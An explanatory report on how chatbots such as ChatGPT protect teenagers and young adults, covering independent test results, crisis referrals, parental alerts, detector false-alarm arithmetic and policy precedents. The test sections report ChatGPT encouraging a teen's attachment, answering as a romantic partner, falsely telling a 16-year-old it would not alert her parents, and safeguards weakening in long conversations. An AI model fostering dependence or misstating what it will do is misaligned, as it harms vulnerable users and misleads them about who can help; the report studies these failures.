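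| Breaks | Reminders, plus Quiet Hours that a linked parent can set | Reminders in long sessions |
| Alerts | To a linked parent, in some high-risk situations | To a trusted contact, if the user has named one |
| Advertising | None, according to OpenAI's help pages | Possible on free accounts |

At 18, users gain privacy from their parents and access to more kinds of conversation. For example, an adult student writing a novel about a friend's suicide can ask ChatGPT to help with the scene. OpenAI also planned to allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, but postponed the change.

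The 18-year-old loses the compulsory content filter and any alerts to her parents, and she may start to see advertisements. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a part of Common Sense Media that tests AI products, found that OpenAI can use chats and stored memories to personalise advertisements. A user who has told ChatGPT that she is lonely may not expect this to affect which advertisements she sees. She can turn personalisation off.

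Many users will lose less protection at 18 than the table suggests, because their parents weren't receiving alerts in the first place. Parental alerts work only if the teenager has linked her account to a parent's, and she can unlink it at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute has also found that most families get little benefit from parental controls, especially those on social media, because many people never set them up or find them confusing.

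The institute found no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. OpenAI therefore gives older teenagers almost no extra freedom, then lifts all the restrictions at 18. It also planned in October 2026 to narrow ChatGPT's answers to teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in conversations that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026).

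### What the Model Spec offers adults

Some of OpenAI's rules on emotional dependence apply at every age. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) says, in a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, that the model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The section covers people who see the model as a companion. So if a 20-year-old tells ChatGPT that she no longer needs her friends, it should give her some encouragement to see them.

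On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

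*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the spec has a new part on context, which explains how earlier conversations and memories should help the model understand what people want. This could matter to adults who use ChatGPT as a companion. Suppose a 20-year-old says in April that she has been treated for anorexia, and in May she asks for a 1,200-calorie diet. If the model considers the April conversation, it has a better reason to be cautious than her age.

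The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they may behave differently. The best evidence of how the models actually behave comes from tests of the teen version.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 messages from test accounts, about half before the August launch and half after it. On October 7, 2026, it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "high risk" a year earlier, but the institute has since changed its tests, so the two ratings do not show that ChatGPT got worse.

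The restrictions on sex and romance worked best. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when a tester spoke to it as though they were already a couple. When she asked whether it was cheating on her, for example, it answered as her partner. It also generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting.

The restrictions on persona had little effect. Testers sent the same 168 messages about friendship, feelings and growing up before and after the launch, and most replies barely changed. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and described things it enjoyed. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it took their concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It usually suggested talking to a trusted adult when the problem was another person, but rarely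 when the problem was the user's attachment to ChatGPT.

Testers saw only two break reminders in almost 2,000 messages, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split between several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the time a teenager has spent on the app. Quiet Hours shut the app down, but testers could get around them by changing the device's time zone.

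#### Crisis referrals

Before testing crisis responses, three psychiatrists chose 201 messages that warranted a referral. Testers sent these messages from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, then recorded whether each reply mentioned a helpline, a particular kind of professional, a general medical resource or a trusted adult.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
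|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of the three kinds of resource | 77% | 74% |
| A suggestion to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

If we treat the replies as independent, chance alone would produce a change in helpline referrals at least this large about 2.5% of the time. The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. The institute notes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused either fall.

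Helpline referrals varied widely by type of problem. For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a helpline fell from 88% to 77% after the launch, while the share naming any resource stayed at 88%. Helpline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The share of replies naming any resource is the fairer measure, because a helpline is not the only reasonable answer to a message about depression. By that measure, ChatGPT still named no resource for about one in four messages, when the institute expected no more than one in 20.

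ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to these messages included one, often about whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. Without such questions, the model has less information to help it distinguish an old injury from an emergency.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the results, citing larger-scale data in which it displayed more helpline information to users under 18 during the test period. Both findings could be right, because the institute sent the same messages twice, while OpenAI observed real users, whose conversations may have changed. More displays could mean better detection or more teenagers writing about suicide.

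#### Parental alerts

In a separate test of parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and had testers describe suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the weeks-long tests, parent accounts received four alerts. The two sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, while the two sent after the launch came within an hour.

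OpenAI's objection here is stronger. It says alerts work only after an account has been linked for about three hours, and that most of the test may have taken place before then. The institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion, but the accounts linked for less than three hours are weak evidence. The others still suggest a problem, although the institute did not say how many there were.

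The institute suspects that ChatGPT sends alerts only after a long history of worrying conversations, but four alerts are too few to establish that. A more informative test would use accounts that had been linked for a week, half with such a history and half without. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which one might expect to make it more lenient.

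One account registered to a 16-year-old received a reply that ChatGPT would not contact her parents, even though alerts were turned on. The Enneking allegation is the reverse, that ChatGPT promised to alert someone and nobody came. Either user would have made decisions based on a false belief about who might find out.

### Do tests cover young adults?

No major published test appears to have used personas aged 18 to 25. The youngest personas get the most attention because child-safety groups pay for much of the testing. In August 2025, for example, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses harmful. Earlier research by Common Sense Media, described in a story about that study on radio station KPUG's website, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's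 advice. If trust keeps falling with age, a harmful reply may have less effect on a 20-year-old than on a 13-year-old, but that research covered only teenagers.

In a week-long test of age prediction, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers posed as 13-year-olds on accounts with a stated age of 19, so those accounts don't show how chatbots treat young adults. OpenAI told Fried that the software may need up to two weeks to predict a user's age and that users get some added protection in the meantime.

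The institute's persona closest in age to young adults was Vivian, a 17-year-old who had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder. She asked ChatGPT to support a strict diet before a competition and later mentioned fainting after practice. A 19-year-old university athlete could send the same messages. Testers could register one account as a 17-year-old and another as a 19-year-old, send identical messages from both and compare the replies. This would show whether adults get less help in a crisis or only fewer restrictions on subjects such as romance.

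If 75% of replies to the 17-year-old included a suitable resource and 65% of replies to the 19-year-old did, testers would need about 330 messages on each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The institute's 201 messages would often be too few to detect it.

### How a chatbot responds to an adult in crisis

When the user is an adult, a chatbot has no parent to alert, so its response depends more on what the model writes and what the user decides to do. The response usually begins with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, such as whether they suggest suicidal intent. A simple list of keywords would flag "this essay is killing me" and miss "I won't need my things after Friday". A good classifier considers the surrounding conversation but still makes mistakes.

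If the classifier detects a risk, the provider can change the chatbot's instructions or switch to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to models that spend more time reasoning before they reply. When answering a question about medicine, a better model may take into account an earlier message about wanting to die. But switching models can change the chatbot's tone while the user is upset. A sudden change to formal language might feel like rejection to someone who regards the chatbot as a friend. Some users complained that OpenAI had switched models without telling them.

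The reply should acknowledge what the user has said, ask whether she is in immediate danger, refuse to give methods, and end any role-play that could encourage her. The provider may also add a panel with a helpline number, so that the number appears whatever the model writes.

The user still has to contact the helpline, and many people won't. Alice Carrier told ChatGPT that she did not want to call one. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times. Repeating the same helpline number may also make people ignore it. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the institute's experts thought none of them needed one. A chatbot might help more by asking why the user doesn't want to call, or by offering to help her text her sister.

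### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

These responses become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI conducted with Stanford psychiatrists, found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit messages about suicide but did worse in longer conversations, where signs of illness emerged gradually.

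One plausible cause is that developers train and test models largely on short exchanges, and less on conversations of 300 messages. Another is that the model continues whatever pattern is in the text. If a character has spent four hours agreeing with the user and calling her by a pet name, a careful question about her safety doesn't fit the pattern well. In a very long conversation, the software may also drop or summarise the earliest messages to save space, so a plan the user described at the start could be lost.

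Even a model that didn't get worse over a conversation would make more mistakes in a longer one, because it writes more replies. If each reply has a 99% chance of being acceptable and the errors are independent, ten replies have a 90% chance of all being acceptable (0.99^10), and 200 replies have a 13% chance. A success rate that sounds high in a test of single messages can therefore be inadequate for someone who talks to a companion all night.

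In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In conversations of several messages, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. These conversations were also designed to be harder, so length may not fully explain the lower scores. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations, but the companies used different tests, so their figures can't be used to tell which model was safer.

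Providers can reduce the problem by running the classifier separately from the model that talks to the user. A separate classifier doesn't have to play a character, so four hours of affectionate role-play should influence it less. Once a user states a plan, it could also keep a warning active for the rest of the conversation. Users may try to withdraw such statements. In the teen test, someone who had described hearing voices wrote that it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the details from its memory, but still recommended talking to an adult.

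Other parts of ChatGPT's software can also fail to account for a crisis. During an escalating conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask the tester which of two replies she preferred. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it asked for an app store rating.

### Involving other people

If a user won't seek help, the provider can ask someone else to step in. OpenAI's trusted contact feature lets adults choose that person in advance, which can be safer than automatically alerting a parent. One of the institute's personas, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. An adult in her position could choose an aunt or a flatmate instead.

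The feature can't help users who never set it up. People usually don't expect a crisis, and those with nobody to name may be at the greatest risk. A provider could offer the feature again when a user first mentions feeling low, before she is in danger.

Human reviewers can check a conversation before the provider contacts anyone. They may notice, for example, that a user wrote a goodbye letter for a character in her play. But OpenAI's small review team already struggles to keep up. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a serious message. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

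In 2025, Altman said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. The company said it was not referring adults' self-harm cases to the police, to protect their privacy. Under this policy, an 18-year-old who has not named a trusted contact can describe a plan for imminent self-harm without OpenAI alerting anyone outside the company.

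### Most alarms are false

Whether a provider should alert someone depends partly on how often its detector is right. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are in crisis in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

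| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 11,300 people, of whom only about 12% are in crisis (1,350 ÷ 11,335).

If the provider responds with a gentle message, such as a question about how the user is and a helpline number, the false alarms do little harm. Nearly 10,000 people see a message they don't need, and most can dismiss it in seconds. The message might help the 1,350 people in crisis who also see it. If it leads one in 50 of them to contact somebody, that is 27 people. The provider could reasonably accept more false alarms to reach some of the 150 people the detector missed.

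Calling the police about everyone the detector flagged would send officers to nearly 10,000 people who were not in crisis, for every million users, every week. Some visits would frighten people or reveal private conversations to their families and flatmates. In the United States, police have injured and killed people during welfare checks. A visit can also harm someone who is in crisis, particularly if it ends in hospital treatment against their will. Users who hear about such visits may stop telling the chatbot when they feel suicidal, and the detector would then miss more of them.

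The detector raises about 7.4 false alarms for every correct one (9,985 ÷ 1,350). On average, an intervention therefore has to do at least 7.4 times as much good for a person in crisis as it does harm to a person who isn't. A gentle message probably meets that standard. A police visit might meet it if it usually saved a life, but most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and many who are planning it can get through the crisis with less drastic help. The US national crisis line, 988, says that fewer than 2% of its calls require emergency services. If the same were true of the 1,350 people correctly flagged, at most 27 would need them, or about one in every 420 people flagged.

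Human review would improve these odds. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the real crises and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They would pass on 1,080 people in crisis and about 500 others, so 68% of the alerts would be correct. That might be accurate enough to notify a trusted contact, whom the user has already agreed to involve. If the alerts went to the police, almost a third of their visits would be to people who were not in crisis.

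Reviewing every flagged case would also take many staff. At five minutes each, 11,335 cases take about 945 hours, which is a week's work for 24 full-time reviewers, for each million users. A service with 800 million weekly users would need about 19,000 reviewers. The service could set the detector to flag only the clearest cases. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, the detector would flag about 850 people per million users, 88% of them correctly, and the service would need only about 1,400 reviewers. But the detector would miss 750 people in crisis per million users instead of 150.

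A provider can use both settings at once, showing a gentle message to everyone the more sensitive detector flags and sending only the clearest cases to reviewers. The reviewers could notify a trusted contact or offer the user a direct connection to a crisis counsellor. The counsellor can ask the user whether she has already hurt herself and how soon she intends to act. Her answers would give the counsellor far better grounds for calling an ambulance than a classifier's score.

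## Should a chatbot treat a 20-year-old differently from a 40-year-old?

Most laws and providers treat a 20-year-old like a 40-year-old, because they separate only minors from adults. Whether they should depends on what extra protection would do for particular people. Three adults show how much that can vary:

- A 19-year-old woman has friends, a job and no history of mental illness. She is writing a romantic novel with a chatbot, which often plays her heroine's lover.
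- A 22-year-old student moved to a new city in September. She talks to a companion for six hours a day and sees almost nobody outside lectures.
- A 45-year-old man is in a manic episode. He has hardly slept for a week and wants a chatbot to help him sell his house and fund an invention.

### Four positions

Supporters of a single line at 18 would let 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds alike make their own decisions. John Stuart Mill's classic defence in *On Liberty* (1859) was that society may not interfere with adults merely for their own good. He excluded children and left it to the law to decide when childhood ends. Sam Altman took a similar view of ChatGPT in 2025, writing that OpenAI wants to "treat our adult users like adults". People can vote, marry and sign a lease at 18, so it seems odd to doubt that they can handle a chatbot. Campaigners often choose this line even when their concerns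 are wider. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) has a section on vulnerable users, but its model state law is about protecting children.

Graded protection would keep some safeguards in place until about 25, as Britain does for online slot machines. The best argument for it is that some risks are concentrated in early adulthood. More than a third of psychotic disorders begin between 18 and 25, and many people that age are living away from their families for the first time. The evidence that 20-year-olds are easier to influence than 40-year-olds is much weaker.

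A third group would give everyone the same strong protection, just as car makers fit seat belts for careful drivers too. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a company whose chatbot behaves like a human adviser should have to act in its users' best interests. That argument doesn't depend on the user's age.

The remaining position is that protection should begin when a user of any age shows signs of vulnerability. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes this approach in its 2021 guidance, which tells banks and insurers to look out for customers whom illness, bereavement or money troubles might put at risk. A bank might notice, for example, that a cautious customer has started spending thousands of pounds at four in the morning.

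| Position | 19-year-old novelist | 22-year-old student | 45-year-old in a manic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line at 18 | Full access | No extra protection | No extra protection |
| Graded to about 25 | May lose romantic scenes or have to prove her age | Might get time limits or break reminders | No extra protection |
| Same strong protection for everyone | Depends on whether the rules restrict romance | The companion can't pressure her to stay | The chatbot shouldn't endorse his delusions |
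| Triggered by signs of vulnerability | Full access, unless software mistakes her fiction for a crisis | Help once her heavy use and isolation become clear | Help if the software recognises the episode |

Graded protection could restrict the novelist, who needs no help, and would do nothing for the man, who could lose his house within weeks. It might suit the student, but she is vulnerable because she is isolated, and she would be in much the same position at 32.

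### Protecting a choice and overriding it

Mill accepted that we may sometimes stop an adult from doing something. If a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by should only warn him. Mill made an exception for a person who is delirious or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from thinking clearly.

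The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not really their own, because they are misinformed, coerced or unable to think clearly. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that someone has made freely and with the relevant facts.

Nothing suggests that the novelist's choices are not her own, so blocking her love scenes would be hard paternalism and would spoil her book. A reminder to take a break would be a minor nuisance if she could turn it off.

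The student's case is harder to judge. Six hours a day may be what she wants, or she may open the app each evening for ten minutes and still be there at two in the morning. The provider could ask her in a calm moment how much time she would like to spend, then remind her of the answer later. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested a similar tool in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, published in 2022. Participants who could set daily limits on social media and other tempting apps spent about 16% less time on those apps. The participants were not isolated companion users, but the result suggests that many adults want to use such apps less than they do. Helping the student keep to a limit she chose would protect her judgement, which a compulsory logout after two hours would override.

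The man in the manic episode fits Mill's exception, since mania can make a ruinous plan look brilliant. But a chatbot can't diagnose him, and many people sell a house to start a business. English law on mental capacity presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and it doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't. So the chatbot should be slow to refuse him outright.

Without overriding him, the chatbot can still decline to call the invention a work of genius, point out that he has mentioned not sleeping, and suggest that he talk to his sister before he signs anything. Erickson suggests asking how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it would affect other people. On those criteria, selling a family home justifies much more caution than a question about vaping, which Erickson thinks a chatbot should be free to answer.

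He could also have prepared for this while he was well. Some people with bipolar disorder write advance statements for doctors and relatives about what to do when an episode begins. A chatbot could store a similar instruction, such as "if I write all night about a business plan, remind me of last March and offer to message my sister". He may be furious about the reminder when he is manic, but he will have asked for it himself.

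### Exploitation

A company can also exploit people whose judgement is good. Suppose a plumber charges a family ten times the normal price on the coldest night of the year. The family is right to accept, because the pipes would burst otherwise, but the plumber has still taken unfair advantage of them.

The student could be in a similar position. If she has nobody else to talk to, paying for a companion may be sensible. The provider would exploit her loneliness if it made the companion plead with her whenever she tried to leave, or charged extra to stop it from becoming cold. Banning these practices would restrict the company without taking away anything she had asked for. It is hard to see why the ban should protect only minors, as Washington's does, when a lonely 50-year-old could have the same complaint.

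A rule could forbid an app from using a character's feelings to keep a user from closing the app, and still allow possessive characters in scenes that users request. This would address the objection that some adults enjoy such characters. A novelist, for example, may ask for a scene in which her heroine's lover begs the heroine not to go, and that scene ends when the novelist finishes the chapter.

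### Equal treatment and age-discrimination law

A rule that treats people differently by age is less obviously unfair than one based on race or sex, because everyone who lives long enough passes through the same ages. If all users have a restricted chatbot until 25 and a full one afterwards, nobody is worse off than anyone else over a whole life. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure examines this argument in *Justice Across Ages* (2021) and adds that people of different ages should also be able to relate to each other as equals. A rule that implied 24-year-olds were still children could undermine that equality, even if they all got full access later.

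Anti-discrimination law varies by place. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects adults from age discrimination by businesses but allows different treatment that a business can objectively justify. A company that blocked romance on its companion app for everyone under 25 would therefore need good evidence that romantic chats were riskier for young adults, and would have to explain why milder measures would not be enough.

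California's Unruh Civil Rights Act could be a bigger obstacle. In Candelore v. Tinder (2018), an appeal court let a customer sue the dating app for charging people aged 30 and over more for its premium service. Tinder argued that younger people had less money, but the court said a business could not rely on such a generalisation about a whole age group. A court might also reject a chatbot provider's decision to restrict 20-year-olds on the grounds that young people are impulsive.

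The provider would be in a stronger position if a statute required the restriction. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a legislature usually needs only a rational basis for treating people differently by age. The First Amendment would be the greater obstacle if the law limited what adults could discuss.

### Lower slot stakes for ages 18 to 24

Britain's stake limits for online slot machines are probably the closest precedent for protecting younger adults more than older ones. There was no legal limit before 2025. The maximum bet per spin has been £5 since April 9 that year, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since May 21, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026).

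In its *Government response to consultation* (2024), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) gave its reasons for treating young adults differently. Young adults had the highest average problem-gambling score of any age group. They also tended to have less money, were often managing it for the first time, and might have moved away from people who supported them. DCMS also cited continuing brain development, which is a weaker reason because it doesn't show how young adults gamble.

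Data on actual bets showed that 2.1% of those aged 18 to 24 bet more than £2 on most of their spins, compared with 3.9% of older adults. The case for a lower stake limit for young adults therefore depended on how much harm they suffered, not on how much they bet.

That harm was still uncommon. In the survey DCMS used, 1% of people aged 16 to 24 were problem gamblers, compared with 0.3% of people of all ages. People aged 16 to 24 make up about 13% of Britons over 15, so these rates imply that roughly half of problem gamblers, or slightly more, were 25 or older. A limit that covered only young adults would have missed them, which is a good reason for having the £5 limit as well.

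Respondents to the consultation objected that a separate online slots stake limit for young adults would be discriminatory and might push them towards illegal sites. DCMS answered that young adults' higher risk of harm objectively justified the difference. The government had earlier preferred a flat limit, which would be simple for customers to understand and relatively easy for operators to introduce, according to the UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment*.

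It is too early to say whether the lower limit works. The Gambling Commission compared January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, when neither limit was in force.

| Measure for online slots | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Customers' total losses | Up 12%, to £773 million |
| Number of spins | Up 7% |
| Active accounts | Up 6% |
| Average loss per session | Down from £4.01 to £3.82 |
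| Share of sessions longer than an hour | Down from 5.9% to 4.4% |

DCMS had expected the limits to reduce losses on slots by about 5%, but losses rose faster than the number of accounts. They might have risen even more without the limits. Some operators changed how they measure a session during the year, which may explain part of the encouraging falls in the last two rows. None of these figures separates younger from older adults, so we can't tell from them what the £2 limit did. An official evaluation, which includes diary studies with young people who gamble, is due by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, *Evaluation update*, 2026).

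Two differences make the rule harder to copy for chatbots. British gambling sites already have to verify their customers' ages, while most chatbot providers do not know whether a user is 24 or 26. A stake limit is also a smaller restriction than a ban on romantic role-play, because a 20-year-old can still play the same games for £2, while the ban would take away the whole activity.

The slot rule deals with uncertain ages much as New York's Article 48 does. An operator that can't tell customers under 25 from older ones must apply the £2 limit to everyone, so it can't profit from poor age checks. For chatbots, this approach would work better with a mild safeguard, such as a break reminder, than with a strict one.

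### Credit cards before 21

The US precedent has much better evidence. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 barred companies from issuing a credit card to anyone under 21 who could not show a way to repay the debt or find an older co-signer. It also restricted card marketing on university campuses.

The rule reduced access to credit cards. *Are Young Borrowers Bad Borrowers?* (Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak, 2013) compared people just under and over the age limit before and after the change. Those under 21 became 8 percentage points less likely to have a card, from a starting point of 55%, and those who had one were more likely to have a co-signer.

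But the people it restricted had not been the worst borrowers. Before the Act, cardholders under 21 were more likely than those aged 21 to 23 to miss a payment, but much less likely to default seriously. Serious default was most common in middle age. People who chose to get a card early were also more reliable borrowers than those who waited. Debbaut and colleagues conclude that the rule made credit more expensive for young people later, because they had less time to build a credit history. The Boston Fed paper *Consumption, Credit, and the Missing Young* found that more young adults were missing from credit records after the Act, and that this had only partly reversed by 2018.

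The limits on campus marketing seem to have worked better. *When Consumer Financial Protection Spills Over* found that students borrowed 8.4% more in student loans afterwards, and less affluent students borrowed 14% more. Student loans are usually cheaper than credit card debt, and the paper's model suggests that students were better off overall. Their grades and on-time graduation rates also improved. When a rule makes one product harder to get, its effect depends on what people use instead. A student who loses access to a supervised companion chatbot might join a club, or she might download an app with no safeguards.

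The same Act also limited the fees companies could charge cardholders of every age. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied 160 million accounts and estimated that these limits saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. They found no sign that banks had raised interest charges or cut lending in response. People with low credit scores saved about $58 per account each year, and everyone else saved about $8. The limits therefore helped vulnerable customers most, without anyone having to identify them or ask their age.

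A warning required by the Act had much less effect. Monthly statements had to show how much people would save by paying off their balance within three years, but the share of accounts paying at that rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Notices that a chatbot is not human may have similarly small effects.

Rules that apply to adults of all ages can also have unintended effects. US regulators at first required credit card companies to check that applicants of any age could repay from their own income or assets. That shut out many people who looked after children at home and relied on a partner's salary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later dropped the requirement for people aged 21 and over. A strict limit on emotional conversations with chatbots could similarly hurt adults whom legislators had not thought about, such as a housebound man who talks to his companion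 all afternoon.

The fee limits worked because they restricted what companies did while still letting customers borrow. The equivalent for chatbots would be a ban on manipulating users of any age when they try to say goodbye. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislators, supports this general approach. It recommends regulating design features rather than content, and setting defaults that protect privacy but still leave users a choice.

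### Privacy, stigma and the loss of support

Protection that responds to signs of vulnerability would suit all three users, if it worked. It would leave the novelist alone, offer the student help and slow the man down. But it would have to analyse everyone's conversations, and a false alarm could interrupt the novelist in the middle of a sad scene.

Gambling companies already use software to detect which customers to contact about their gambling. In the first three months of 2026, British operators made 5.2 million such contacts, 32% more than a year earlier, the Gambling Commission reports. Some of the rise came from changes to the detection software. Most of the contacts were automated, and the number that staff made directly fell by 9%. The figures don't show whether the messages helped anyone, but they suggest that a chatbot provider with a duty to respond might rely on automated messages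 because they cost less.

Stigma could make detection less effective. If a diagnosis of bipolar disorder led to a permanently restricted account, the 45-year-old would have good reason to hide it, and the chatbot would have less information when he became ill. A provider can reduce this problem by responding to the current conversation without attaching a lasting label to the account. It should also keep information about users' mental health from advertisers. An age-based rule stigmatises individuals less because it applies to everyone of that age, but many 24-year-olds would still find it patronising.

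The student has the most to lose from a badly designed response. If the provider limited her to one hour a day, she would not necessarily spend the other five with friends. Researchers in the University of British Columbia trial found someone for participants to text, but nobody would do that for her. She may also be a lesbian whose family and flatmates are hostile. She might grieve for the companion, as some Replika users did in 2023.

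A gentler response would keep the companion available but change what it encourages. The companion could ask what happened to the classmate the user mentioned in October, help her write to him, and suggest a student society that meets on Thursdays. If she says she prefers to stay in, the companion should accept that and perhaps ask again in a few weeks.

### Chatbot companies as fiduciaries

Several legal scholars would start with the provider's loyalty to the user rather than the user's age. A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first because that person relies on them. For example, if the other side offers a lawyer a job, she can't let that lead her to advise her client to accept a bad settlement.

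In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposes extending this idea to digital companies. He describes an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of a relationship with another person. Companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty because they know a great deal about people who know little about them. Balkin argues that such duties can be consistent with the First Amendment. The law already restricts what doctors and lawyers do with their clients' secrets, even though they have a right to free speech.

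Erickson applies the idea to chatbots but argues that the duty arises because the company has designed the chatbot to seem understanding, attentive and competent to give advice, rather than because the company holds data. The company could still want people to use its chatbot, but it would have to put their interests before engagement. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest and could not harm users by selling what they confided.

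Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a duty of loyalty would prohibit companies from exploiting users' emotional reliance. Marks would not apply fiduciary duties to every relationship between a person and an AI system. A student who talks to her companion chatbot every night has a much stronger claim to this protection than someone who asks ChatGPT to convert ounces to grams.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known critique of Balkin's proposal. Khan and Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to users when its business depends on watching them and holding their attention. Its directors also have duties to shareholders, who may profit when users stay longer than is good for them. Unlike a doctor, who can earn a living by making patients well, a platform that sells advertising earns less when people log off. *A General Defense of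 Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their view that the model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms.

Balkin has replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. That answers the legal objection fairly well, but the practical one remains. A company with a strong reason to be disloyal will look for ways around a vague duty, and courts would find it hard to tell a warm companion from a manipulative one.

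Khan and Pozen also fear that the idea will make legislators complacent. If Facebook could call itself a trusted fiduciary, legislators might lose interest in its market power and its surveillance-based business model. This worry applies less to small companion apps, which have little market power, than to OpenAI, Google and Meta. But even a small app might lead lonely people to trust it too much by advertising its "duty of loyalty".

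Privacy scholarship offers a somewhat narrower duty. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) targets self-dealing, in which a company serves itself at the expense of people who trust it with their data. A court could apply a ban on self-dealing more easily than a duty to do whatever is best for the student, because it would only have to decide whether the provider had used her loneliness to sell her something, not how many friends she should have.

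A fiduciary owes a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old the same loyalty, and would treat them differently only when their needs differed. For example, a good lawyer explains a lease more slowly to a client who has never signed one, whatever the client's age.

### Professional guidance and young adults' preferences

The American Psychological Association gives some support to grading protection by age. In its June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, it defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25 and asks developers for safeguards suited to young people, including healthy boundaries with simulated relationships. But it warns that age is an unreliable guide to maturity. In its November 2025 advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, it asks companies to prevent unhealthy dependence among all users, including adults, with specific protections for children, teenagers and other vulnerable people.

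Health services have begun to extend help, rather than restrictions, beyond 18. In 2019, England's National Health Service committed to mental health services designed for people up to 25, partly because many patients lost their care when they had to move to adult services. A chatbot provider could do something similar by telling a 20-year-old about her university's counselling service. She could ignore the suggestion, and it would do no harm if the provider had her age wrong.

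No published survey appears to have asked people aged 18 to 25 whether they want extra protection from companion chatbots. This age group also had little input when DCMS consulted on slot machines. None of the organisations that let DCMS publish their names specifically represents students or young adults.

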